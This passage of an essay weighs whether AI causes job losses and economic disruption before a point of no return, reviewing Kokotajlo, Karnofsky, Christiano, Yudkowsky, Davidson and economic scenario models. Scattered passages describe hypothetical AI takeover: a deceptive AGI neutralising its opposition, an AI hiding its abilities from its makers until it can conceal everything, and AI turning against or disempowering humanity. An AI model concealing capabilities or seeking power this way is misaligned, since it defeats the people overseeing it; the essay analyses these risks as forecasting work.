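A deeper problem is that the conquests and industrial growth depended on different inventions. Ocean-going ships and guns made the conquests possible, while steam engines and factories later sped up growth. In the terms of the inequality, the dangerous ability came more than 200 years before the economic one, so the conquests would have come first even if factories had spread instantly. With AI, the same model may be able both to do office work and to plan a campaign of persuasion. The conquests show that a dangerous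 ability can come long before an economic one, but they give no reason to think that it will with AI.

The Aztecs could not have foreseen the Spanish conquest from the markets of their capital in 1518, because the Spanish had built their ships and guns elsewhere. If developers hoard their AI, outsiders could similarly get no economic warning. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, because he saw no obvious counterpart in it to AI disobeying its makers. He also wondered whether the ships correspond to computers and the internet, which have already arrived, and AI to the steam engine.

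### A slow takeoff without faster growth

If growth is a bad measure of takeoff, something else has to replace it. Kokotajlo proposes to call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the first major point of no return has five features:

- Warning shots: AI systems fail in smaller ways that people can learn from before one fails catastrophically.
- Variety: the important systems differ from one another and are not all adjusted copies of one model, which would probably share its faults.
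- Awareness of risk: many more people are very worried about AI.
- Many actors: progress is spread across a large number of projects.
- General upheaval: important things happen fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation in ways nobody expected.

These features would affect whether people could prevent a disaster, and growth matters mainly as a rough sign of them. Kokotajlo expects growth to correlate with them only loosely, and he describes two scenarios in which it doesn't.

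In the first scenario, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A deceptive AGI needs much less time because it only has to neutralise its opposition, so the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. The takeoff is still slow by Kokotajlo's definition. Weaker AI has already become enormously profitable, there have been plenty of warning shots, and everyone is alarmed. Soon after AGI arrives, research accelerates so much that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

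In the second, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's main computing centres. They build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, or about $20 million per working year. It is poor at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opposition. The economy changes more gradually because the AGI is so expensive, needs more computing power, and is still under restrictions its makers imposed. By Christiano's measure of growth this is a slow takeoff, yet people have almost no time to react.

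Only the second scenario clearly contradicts the two-stage picture. In the first, the profitable weaker systems come before the point of no return, and they could have put many people out of work by then even though world output had barely changed. In the second, the dangerous AI arrives suddenly and is too expensive to replace ordinary workers. It would have to stay that expensive, or its owners would have to keep it to themselves, until it achieved its goals.

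### Growth and disruption

The essay is about growth, but the two-stage picture is about disruption, which can come much sooner. A program can displace workers without changing output, as in the town with ten bookkeepers, while 9 percent world growth may still be decades away. Someone replying to the short forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes this point about typists, asking which measures would have shown computers replacing them if GDP didn't.

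In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies with many uses, such as the steam engine and the computer, require costly restructuring. These technologies may therefore reduce output, productivity and employment at first. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point, since it would delay growth, which supports his case. But the first stage of the two-stage picture also includes a fall in employment, so the comment weakens his case as an objection to that picture. If AI follows this pattern, the restructuring would bring economic disruption sooner and delay the boom.

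Growth and disruption could also arrive together. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in which productivity booms while real wage growth collapses and white-collar workers move into worse-paid jobs. Commentators in the scenario call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit annual rate. Part of that is inflation, so real growth is probably below Kokotajlo's 9 percent, even though the disruption is severe. The scenario is fictional and is not evidence that events will go this way, but it is internally consistent.

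Kokotajlo's threshold of nine percent annual growth is very demanding. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which AI makes GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, well beyond what most economic studies of AI project. Spread over four years, that would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, just enough to bring a country growing at 2 percent up to the threshold. Many people would have had to change jobs before growth reached that level.

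Financial markets can react faster still, because investors trade on expectations. Shares in accounting firms could crash before any program can do the accounts, which would make the economic lag negative. Employers may also stop hiring in anticipation. If the economic ability arrived in 2027, AI might plausibly cause a market shock in 2026, layoffs in one profession in 2028, lasting unemployment in 2033 and 9 percent growth in 2036. If the point of no return came in 2031, only the market shock and the layoffs would come before it, so the two-stage picture would be right about layoffs but wrong about lasting unemployment.

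A longer version of the essay, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, ends with three objections. The first is that every measure is imperfect, but growth is at least concrete and easy to observe. Kokotajlo replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one, and that better measures are available.

Another objection is that major economic uses of AI will surely come before the point of no return, even if faster growth does not, and that the value of AI companies might track them well. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls the market value of the leading AI projects "a significantly better proxy" than world output. This is a large concession if his argument is applied to the two-stage picture, since it allows that investors may see powerful AI coming when growth figures show no sign of it. The concession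 doesn't extend to disruption, because a company can become very valuable before its products put anyone out of work.

The remaining objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30 percent. By then, he thinks, it might well have automated the tasks needed for at least one kind of takeover. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about growth, but an economy could hardly get that far without serious disruption. In a country with 100 million workers, 30 percent of tasks is as much work as 30 million people do, though many of them would find other work. For the danger to come before disruption as well as growth, the dangerous tasks would have to be among the first few percent that AI learned.

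Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios are more plausible than others when the question is about economic disruption rather than growth. The need to build factories delays growth much more than layoffs, since an employer can stop hiring without building anything. Hoarding and high prices delay both, because an AI that firms can't buy or afford won't replace their staff. Regulation also delays both where the law requires a human doctor or lawyer, though it does little to protect copywriters. And if an AI needs to win over only a few officials, it might do so before firms have reorganised at all.

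*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with four colleagues, puts some disruption first. In late 2026, the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", and 10,000 people march in Washington against AI. The leading company then withholds its next models, which officials in May 2027 welcome as "breathing room before any job loss". It later releases a cheaper model, and by July hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped. In the darker of the two endings, people lose their last real chance of control around the end of 2027, when GDP is already "ballooning". So even the leading critic of growth as a measure places job losses about a year before the point of no return, though that leaves little time to act on them.

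The blogger Scott Alexander, one of those colleagues, has since published his own estimates of the lags in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50 percent chance that it will within ten. He gives the same chances for reaching the point of no return, so on these numbers alone, either is about equally likely to come first.

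However, the two dates probably depend on each other. Alexander thinks AI could become unstoppable either by being superhuman and widely used, or by being far beyond human ability with some unknown amount of use. The first case requires wide adoption, so a good deal of disruption must come first, but in the second case it doesn't have to. He calls his estimate for the point of no return "hand-wavey" and adds that an AI superhuman at persuasion could bring it sooner. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

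Alexander's median estimate is also that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will arrive four years after AGI. That is well before his median date for AI doing half of knowledge work, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before firms have finished adopting the human-level kind. The two-stage account would seem wrong if disruption meant the loss of half of all office jobs. But losing a tenth would be enough to cause a political crisis, and that would happen years earlier, especially as AI that falls short of Alexander's AGI could already do some of those jobs. Mass unemployment would require far more job losses, and 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that stranger changes could begin before it is possible.

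## Whether narrow AI can cause lasting unemployment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* that if only AI that is good at nearly everything can put people out of work permanently, then narrow AI cannot cause lasting unemployment, and mass unemployment may not come before superintelligence. He was responding to people who see job losses as a near-term problem and the wilder effects of AI as a distant one.

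### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People who lose a job to a machine find another. If AI could drive every truck, more than 3 million Americans would need new work, and they would get it. After centuries of automation, unemployment is about where it was 50 years ago.
2. To keep those drivers out of work permanently, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything anyone pays for.
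3. AI that could do this might need human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skill. It could do everything that, say, 10 percent of people can do.
4. AI that versatile would probably be close to AI that can do everything today's scientists and engineers do. Karnofsky calls this PASTA, and thinks it could lead to an explosion in productivity or even to human extinction.
5. PASTA may come first, because it might not have to match people at some kinds of physical work and social interaction.

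The steady unemployment rate is good evidence that economies create jobs about as fast as machines destroy them. It is weaker evidence that the same people get the new jobs, and it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. About 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one in the mid-1950s, but only about 89 percent did in the mid-2020s. Machines are one possible cause of the decline, along with trade, disability and prison records. Still, the unemployment rate can be low while millions of men have no job and aren't looking for one.

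Karnofsky suggests the drivers could care for people who want human company, do intricate manual work, supply training data on whatever AI still does badly, interview neighbours, or farm, if richer customers want food from small, picturesque farms. He thinks these jobs could pay quite well, because people in a much wealthier society would be competing to hire them. Most of the jobs require physical work or a human presence, so the drivers are safe from lasting unemployment only while robots lag behind software.

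The gap between AI replacing unskilled workers and AI replacing scientists is harder to judge. Many people assume it will last decades, and Karnofsky suspects they are imagining that the same things are hard for AI as for people. The evidence so far mostly supports him. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, while *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil's 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still counts construction and food service workers among those likely to be safe for now. But mathematics requires less physical work than any other science. To do all of biology, AI would need robots, or people willing to carry out its experiments.

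### Unemployment that ends too late

Karnofsky sets temporary unemployment aside because he sees no reason to think it would differ much from the job losses and hiring that go on every day. But the first stage of the two-stage account could happen without permanent unemployment, since five years of unemployment would be enough to disrupt an economy.

The power loom did only one job, but after it spread in the early nineteenth century, as Tawil recounts, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply and many thousands of artisans lost their trade. Britain later employed far more people than before, but too late for many of the weavers. Tawil's modern example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Each remaining worker handles more sales, but if customers buy no more groceries than before, three jobs disappear.

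Firms can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. A law firm might keep its senior lawyers to check an AI's drafts but hire fewer of the juniors who used to write them. The people it doesn't hire are in the same position as the school-leavers in the hypothetical town, though they may well find other work, as Karnofsky would expect. The firm would later be short of senior lawyers because it had trained too few juniors.

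Changing occupation is slower than the truck driver example suggests. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, includes figures on unemployed Americans who found work between 2010 and 2019. Of those who had worked in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), only 19 percent took a job outside that group. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. Although a software engineer could retrain as an electrician, few people in comparable positions have made that kind of change.

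### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how machines affect each one. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model in *Economic Scenarios*, uses a nurse as its example. AI might automate some of her tasks, such as charting patients' vital signs and ordering supplies. It might augment others, such as drafting discharge instructions, which she would still do but get through more of with AI's help. It can't bathe a patient. She may also take on new tasks, such as checking how well an AI decides which patients to see first. Her job would change but still exist, so the share of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to the share of jobs it will eliminate.

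A firm automates a task when a machine does more of it per dollar than a worker does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express this as a comparison of two ratios, the machine's productivity relative to the worker's and the machine's cost relative to the worker's wage. A machine can therefore outperform a worker and still not replace them. Suppose an hour of computing can produce ten contracts or four interviews, while a person can produce one contract or two interviews in an hour. The AI is ten times as productive at contracts but only twice as productive at interviews, so if computing is scarce, firms will follow what economists call comparative advantage, using the AI for contracts and hiring people to do interviews.

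If computing costs $60 an hour and an AI interview takes 15 minutes, the interview costs $15, and a person who does two an hour can earn up to $30. If computing falls to $6 an hour, the same person can earn at most $3. There is still work for her, but no firm will hire her if the minimum wage is above $3, and she may prefer to live on benefits or savings anyway.

Karnofsky's second step therefore needs two corrections. People may keep their jobs even if AI outperforms them at everything, provided computing stays expensive. They may also lose all paid work if hardly anyone will pay for what they still do better than AI.

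The effect on jobs also depends on demand. When a kind of work gets cheaper, firms and customers buy more of it, and the elasticity of substitution measures how much more. At an elasticity of 0.5, if office work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to hands-on work, buyers use roughly 5 percent more of it relative to hands-on work. They spend less on office work overall, so some workers have to leave it. At an elasticity above 1, they would spend more on it, and cheaper office work could draw workers in.

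Consider an economy with 100 workers, half in office tasks and half in hands-on tasks, where each worker produces one unit of work. The standard formula for output from two equally important groups of tasks, as given in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), is

Y = (½L₁^ρ + ½L₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where L₁ and L₂ are the amounts of work in each group and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

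Y = 2 / (1/L₁ + 1/L₂)

which is the harmonic mean of the two amounts.

| | Office work | Hands-on work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI makes office workers ten times as productive, nobody moves | 500 | 50 | 91 |
| The same, but workers move until pay is equal | 240 | 76 | 115 |
| AI does unlimited office work, nobody moves | Unlimited | 50 | 100 |
| AI does unlimited office work, everyone moves | Unlimited | 100 | 200 |

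Unlimited office work at most doubles output if no office workers move to hands-on tasks, because hands-on work becomes the bottleneck. If they all move, output can at most quadruple. In the third row, AI augments office workers instead of replacing them. Five people could now do the office work that fifty did before, but office work is now so cheap that firms want almost five times as much, so 24 people keep their office jobs.

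The effect on pay is larger. Suppose the unlimited AI is free. If all the office workers move to hands-on work, everyone's pay quadruples. If none of them can move, the hands-on workers' pay still quadruples, but the office workers earn nothing, because AI already does more of their work than anyone could want. Whether the office workers gain or lose therefore depends only on whether they can change occupation, and Karnofsky's first step assumes that they can.

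Jones and Tonetti call the bottleneck tasks "weak links" and estimate that they have mattered a great deal. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when.

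The elasticity is also uncertain. *Economic Scenarios* uses a figure of 0.5, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but other estimates are above 1. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios* uses the task model to project paths for the American economy up to 2030. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62 percent, and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only cognitive tasks. As it takes over some of them, firms need fewer cognitive workers, and those who lose their jobs look for new ones. In normal times, searching outside their own group is about a sixth as effective as searching inside it. Wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly, so firms lay off workers they would have kept at lower pay.

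In the modest scenario, AI is used for 4 percent of the work people did before AI, measured by share of pay. It automates half of that work and helps people with the rest, and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the substantial scenario, AI is used for 12 percent of the work, automates three quarters of it, and creates one new task for every four it takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI is used for 30 percent, automates nine tenths of it, and creates no new tasks, and displaced workers find it far harder to change occupation. The paper doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

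| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
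| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The substantial scenario would bring a remarkable boom with only a mild rise in unemployment. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and cognitive employment has fallen by more than a fifth since mid-2026. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

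How much unemployment AI causes depends heavily on how quickly wages fall. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be about 3 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

These results don't settle whether unemployment would last, because the model assumes that total employment always moves back towards its normal level. In the model, AI raises unemployment only while people are moving between occupations. That could take a long time with AI advancing every year, but if AI stopped improving, the displaced workers would eventually find jobs.

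The extreme scenario also gives Karnofsky some support. Its AI could do about 80 percent of all cognitive work, though firms use it for only about half. According to Anthropic, the scenario would probably require AI that helps build better versions of itself, and it would be odd to call such AI narrow. The AI in the substantial scenario, which could do about half of cognitive work, better fits the limited AI of the two-stage picture, and it adds less than one percentage point to unemployment.

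The same researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation. Of the respondents, 52 percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. For a Nobel-level discovery, 39 percent expected AI to make one by then, while 40 percent thought it never would. The median respondent expected a displaced worker to search for about eight months, compared with three in normal times.

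When the researchers ran people's answers through the model, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent. These are very close to the results of the substantial scenario, partly because the survey covered only five of the model's settings and the researchers took the others, including the number of new tasks, from that scenario. They also had to leave out everyone who skipped a question or answered "not sure", which reduced the sample to 3,259.

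The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so manual and caring work stays safe from automation and becomes much better paid. Lasting unemployment would be far more likely if this work were automated too. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) predicted that AI would first reduce the value of cognitive work and that robots able to build more robots would "soon" do the same to physical work. He expected some roles to remain for people, including in sport, art, religion and the oversight of AI.

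The model also leaves out slumps in demand, in which people who lose their jobs spend less and other firms then lay off workers. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore exceed 12 percent. The model leaves out catastrophic risks as well, so its timeline to 2030 can't be used to judge whether a point of no return would come before the job losses.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

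*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a model with no unemployment, so all the harm to workers comes through pay. The model divides job duties into much smaller pieces, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's facial expression, and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the pieces that need the least computing first.

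Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that are left. At first the productivity gain is larger, so wages rise, but later the crowding outweighs it. Eventually people have so few tasks to themselves that some workers have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's pay falls to what an equally productive machine earns.

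If there are K units of capital for each worker, wages reach this floor once machines can do a share K/(1 + K) of all tasks. The simulations start with 4.6 units per worker, so wages reach the floor when machines can do 82 percent of tasks, unless firms invest more. Machines can do 61 percent at the start, so AI would have to learn only a little over half of the remaining tasks. In the model, wages at the floor are about 64 percent lower than at the start.

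This seriously challenges Karnofsky's view that only extraordinarily versatile AI could do lasting damage to workers. AI that could do half of what people now do would still be well short of AGI. Everyone in the model keeps working, but real economies have minimum wages and benefits, so a wage drop of that size would leave many people without jobs.

Investment can prevent the collapse, because with more machines in the economy the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four ways:

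- In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise forever.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
- In the "bout of automation" scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail remains out of reach. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

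The last scenario matters most for the two-stage picture because AI ruins wages for years without ever becoming fully general. It also depends most on the model's simplifications. In the model, machines do a newly automated task only as well as people, so automation brings smaller gains than it probably would in reality. In *Economic Scenarios*, where AI is more productive than the workers it replaces and capital is easier to obtain, average wages rise even in the extreme scenario. When capital is made much harder to add, the average wage in that scenario ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. In both models, then, a great deal depends on how fast firms can build data centres and other equipment.

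People could also refuse to let machines do some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

### Whether this time is different

In his review of Chace's *The Economic Singularity*, Hanson objects that people have wrongly expected automation to cause lasting unemployment before. He writes that every boom in automation has led people to say that this time is different, mainly because of impressive demonstrations they had just seen. Chace's case rests on the premises that machines have made progress with images and language, can in principle do the tasks that make up jobs, and are improving exponentially. Hanson answers that all three could have been true for centuries and could stay true for centuries more.

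Exponential progress is compatible with such a long wait. If automating each further share of work requires a machine several times more powerful than the last, exponential growth in power produces slow, steady job losses, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

Hanson also rejected Chace's claim that mass unemployment would shrink the economy because the jobless would stop buying things. He argued that an economy needs high average demand, which the rich can supply even if the typical person has less to spend. This is right about the long run, but a sudden shift of income from wages to profits could cause a slump before investment and luxury spending caught up.

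He offered to bet Chace $5,000 against $100 that AI would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. That decade is almost over, and each was partly right. Machines did become very good at images and speech, as Chace expected, but their effect on employment so far has been muted.

The usual answer to Hanson, which Gates gave in 2026, is that AI can replace human thought itself. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks a case "can certainly be made" that this time is different, because automating intelligence may have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did. The argument is more precise when put in terms of Korinek and Suh's small tasks. New jobs have always appeared, and Tawil reports that 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. (Chace's claim that 90 percent of Americans work in occupations from before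 1900 probably counts occupations much more broadly.) But a new job is mostly a new combination of old abilities. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI, has to define a goal, write, read, and judge the result, all of which people did long before AI. A machine that could already do all of these things could do the new job as soon as it existed.

That is a good answer, but it supports Karnofsky more than it supports the two-stage account. A machine that has nearly all the old abilities, and so can do nearly every new job, is close to AGI by Davidson's definition. As AI becomes more general, the case that this time is different gets stronger, but it gives less support to the claim that limited AI is enough to cause lasting unemployment.

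Limited AI could also improve quickly. Tawil notes that many earlier technologies improved over decades and affected particular sectors, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a program would normally try payroll or insurance next, but a fast-improving program might be able to do those jobs too before she finished retraining. Her unemployment would be temporary by Karnofsky's standard, since caring and manual jobs would still exist. But in the bout of automation that Korinek and Suh model, wages take about nine years to begin recovering, more than twice as long as Alexander expects AI to take to go from AGI to surpassing the top human geniuses.

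## How much time would separate the two stages

Estimates of the time between the two stages range from almost nothing to decades, partly because researchers use different start and end points. If the gap were shorter than nine years, superintelligence would arrive before nine years of depressed wages had passed.

### Christiano's doubling test

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

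"Slow" is a misleading word for what he meant. Suppose people's output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, while AI's output starts at 1.4 and triples every year.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
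| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Yet AI goes from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses similar arithmetic to argue that people picture the wrong curve when they hear of the test. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people do. World output would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

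The historical record supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found none after 3000 BC. But estimates of output before then are very rough, and there have been few big accelerations since.

### What weaker AI could do

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Growth would be almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as with the stronger one. Developers would also have a strong reason to build the weaker AI first, because anyone able to raise the money for an AI that could take over the world could have spent half as much on a weaker one six months earlier and made enormous profits in the meantime.

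Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021, then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until one day "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He agreed that a powerful AI would have slightly weaker predecessors, but did not agree that their effects would be only slightly weaker. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain technology but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world.

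Yudkowsky thought AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that was great at it. He thought AI that improves AI could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

A dangerous AI might also hide its abilities. If it could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would expect to be caught and would wait until it could conceal everything. Its makers might see nothing alarming before then.

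Regulators might delay the products of even a well-behaved AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely help. He imagined that the company whose AI ended the world would already have the technology for a true self-driving car but would still be a few years away from getting it approved.

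Christiano expected weaker AI to be useful because developers would try hard to make it useful. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could leave a small change with huge scientific benefits undiscovered for a long time. AI companies would look for such changes and find them early. He also expected the industry to be spending perhaps trillions of dollars by the time AI became dangerous, which would leave few unexpected gains that were easy to find. He doubted that regulators in every country would block new factories, solar panels, robots and power lines.

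Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one AI could make itself vastly more powerful in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have become powerful first. A month is still too short for an economy to change much, so his argument depends on weaker systems being in wide use for years before any such rapid self-improvement.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. AI coding tools now earn billions of dollars a year, so weaker AI became valuable much faster than he expected. That supports his broader claim that AI would be worth a lot of money before it was overwhelmingly powerful. But Yudkowsky deserves some credit too, because he had said that if any product's revenue jumped sharply, he would bet on one in a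 lightly regulated field such as coding.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on more than their tone suggested. Yudkowsky said that 10 percent economic growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought a year of 10 percent growth before any catastrophe was very likely, though it might come too late to be helpful. They had much more trouble finding an early sign that Yudkowsky was right. Years of ordinary growth would fit his view, but also a world in which AI never became dangerous.

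In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also accepts that there is a good chance of a catastrophe that looks like an abrupt coup by AI systems. He thinks people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable.

The two-stage account could be right on either view, because it requires economic disruption rather than fast growth. Kokotajlo's criticism of growth measures helps show this. Even Yudkowsky allowed that someone might sell a superhuman translation program for six months before the end, long enough to put some translators out of work. Christiano's scenario leaves governments a few years to act. But the world economy would be growing much faster in those years than it ever has, and the AI that officials were writing rules for would be out of date by the time they finished.

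### Davidson's distance and speed

Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimates the time from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. Davidson calculates this by dividing the capability gap between those two points by the rate at which AI improves across it.

The time between the two stages depends on how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the more capable AI, and on how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Effective compute also counts improvements in software, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half as much calculation doubles it. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20 percent of tasks. Effective compute grows through better software,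 cheaper computing and bigger budgets.

If the gap is a factor of G and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, takeoff lasts

T = log G / log g

years. With Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, tenfold growth gives 4/1 = 4 years, and hundredfold growth gives 4/2 = 2 years.

| Gap in effective compute | Growth of 3.2 times a year | Growth of 10 times a year | Growth of 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
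| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10,000-fold | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 million-fold | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Davidson considered this whole range of gaps plausible. A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI gave growth of about 3.2 times a year, and so a takeoff of eight years. The takeoff lengthened to about twelve years when he modelled human investment more carefully and included more of its bottlenecks, then shortened to about five when he let AI automate part of the research and part of the wider economy. Once he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, the median was about three years.

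His own probabilities, published with Open Philanthropy in 2023, were close to the model's. He gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last less than about four months, 20 percent that it would last less than ten months, 50 percent less than three years, and 80 percent less than ten years. He gave a 10 percent chance that it would last more than twenty years.

He also expected AGI to become superintelligence in less than a year. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and AGI would multiply the effort going into improving it by more than ten. By these estimates, most of the time for adjusting to AI would come before AGI.

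The median date for AGI in Davidson's model was 2043. People who now expect AGI much sooner should probably expect a shorter takeoff too, because in the model takeoff is shorter when AGI comes earlier. If AGI is easy to build, it cannot require vastly more compute than the AI just before it. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips, so they could quickly buy more. When Davidson assumed that AGI needed only a hundred-thousandth as much compute as his best guess, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of one shorter than three years rose from 50 to 70 percent.

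All these figures describe what AI could do, because "readily" assumes that firms make adopting it a priority. Many firms will have other priorities, and licensing laws, unions or customers who want to deal with a person may hold back the rest. The AI at the start of Davidson's takeoff could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms put it to every profitable use, but they might be using it for only a fraction of those uses.

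Davidson tentatively expected AI's adoption to lag behind its abilities if it did what its makers wanted. He thought AI might go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to all of them in about three years, while its actual use might take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent. If AI turned against its makers, he expected its impact to grow faster than its abilities, because it would no longer have to wait for people to deploy it.

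He also estimated about a 15 percent chance that some AI would be able to disempower humanity before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. He thought AI would probably be able to do more than 85 percent of cognitive tasks before it became that dangerous, and $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6 percent of them.

This supports two-stage accounts less than it appears to. A 6 percent share lies between the modest and substantial scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which AI is used for 4 and 12 percent of work and unemployment hardly rises. AI could therefore pass $3 trillion without causing the disruption that most two-stage accounts predict.

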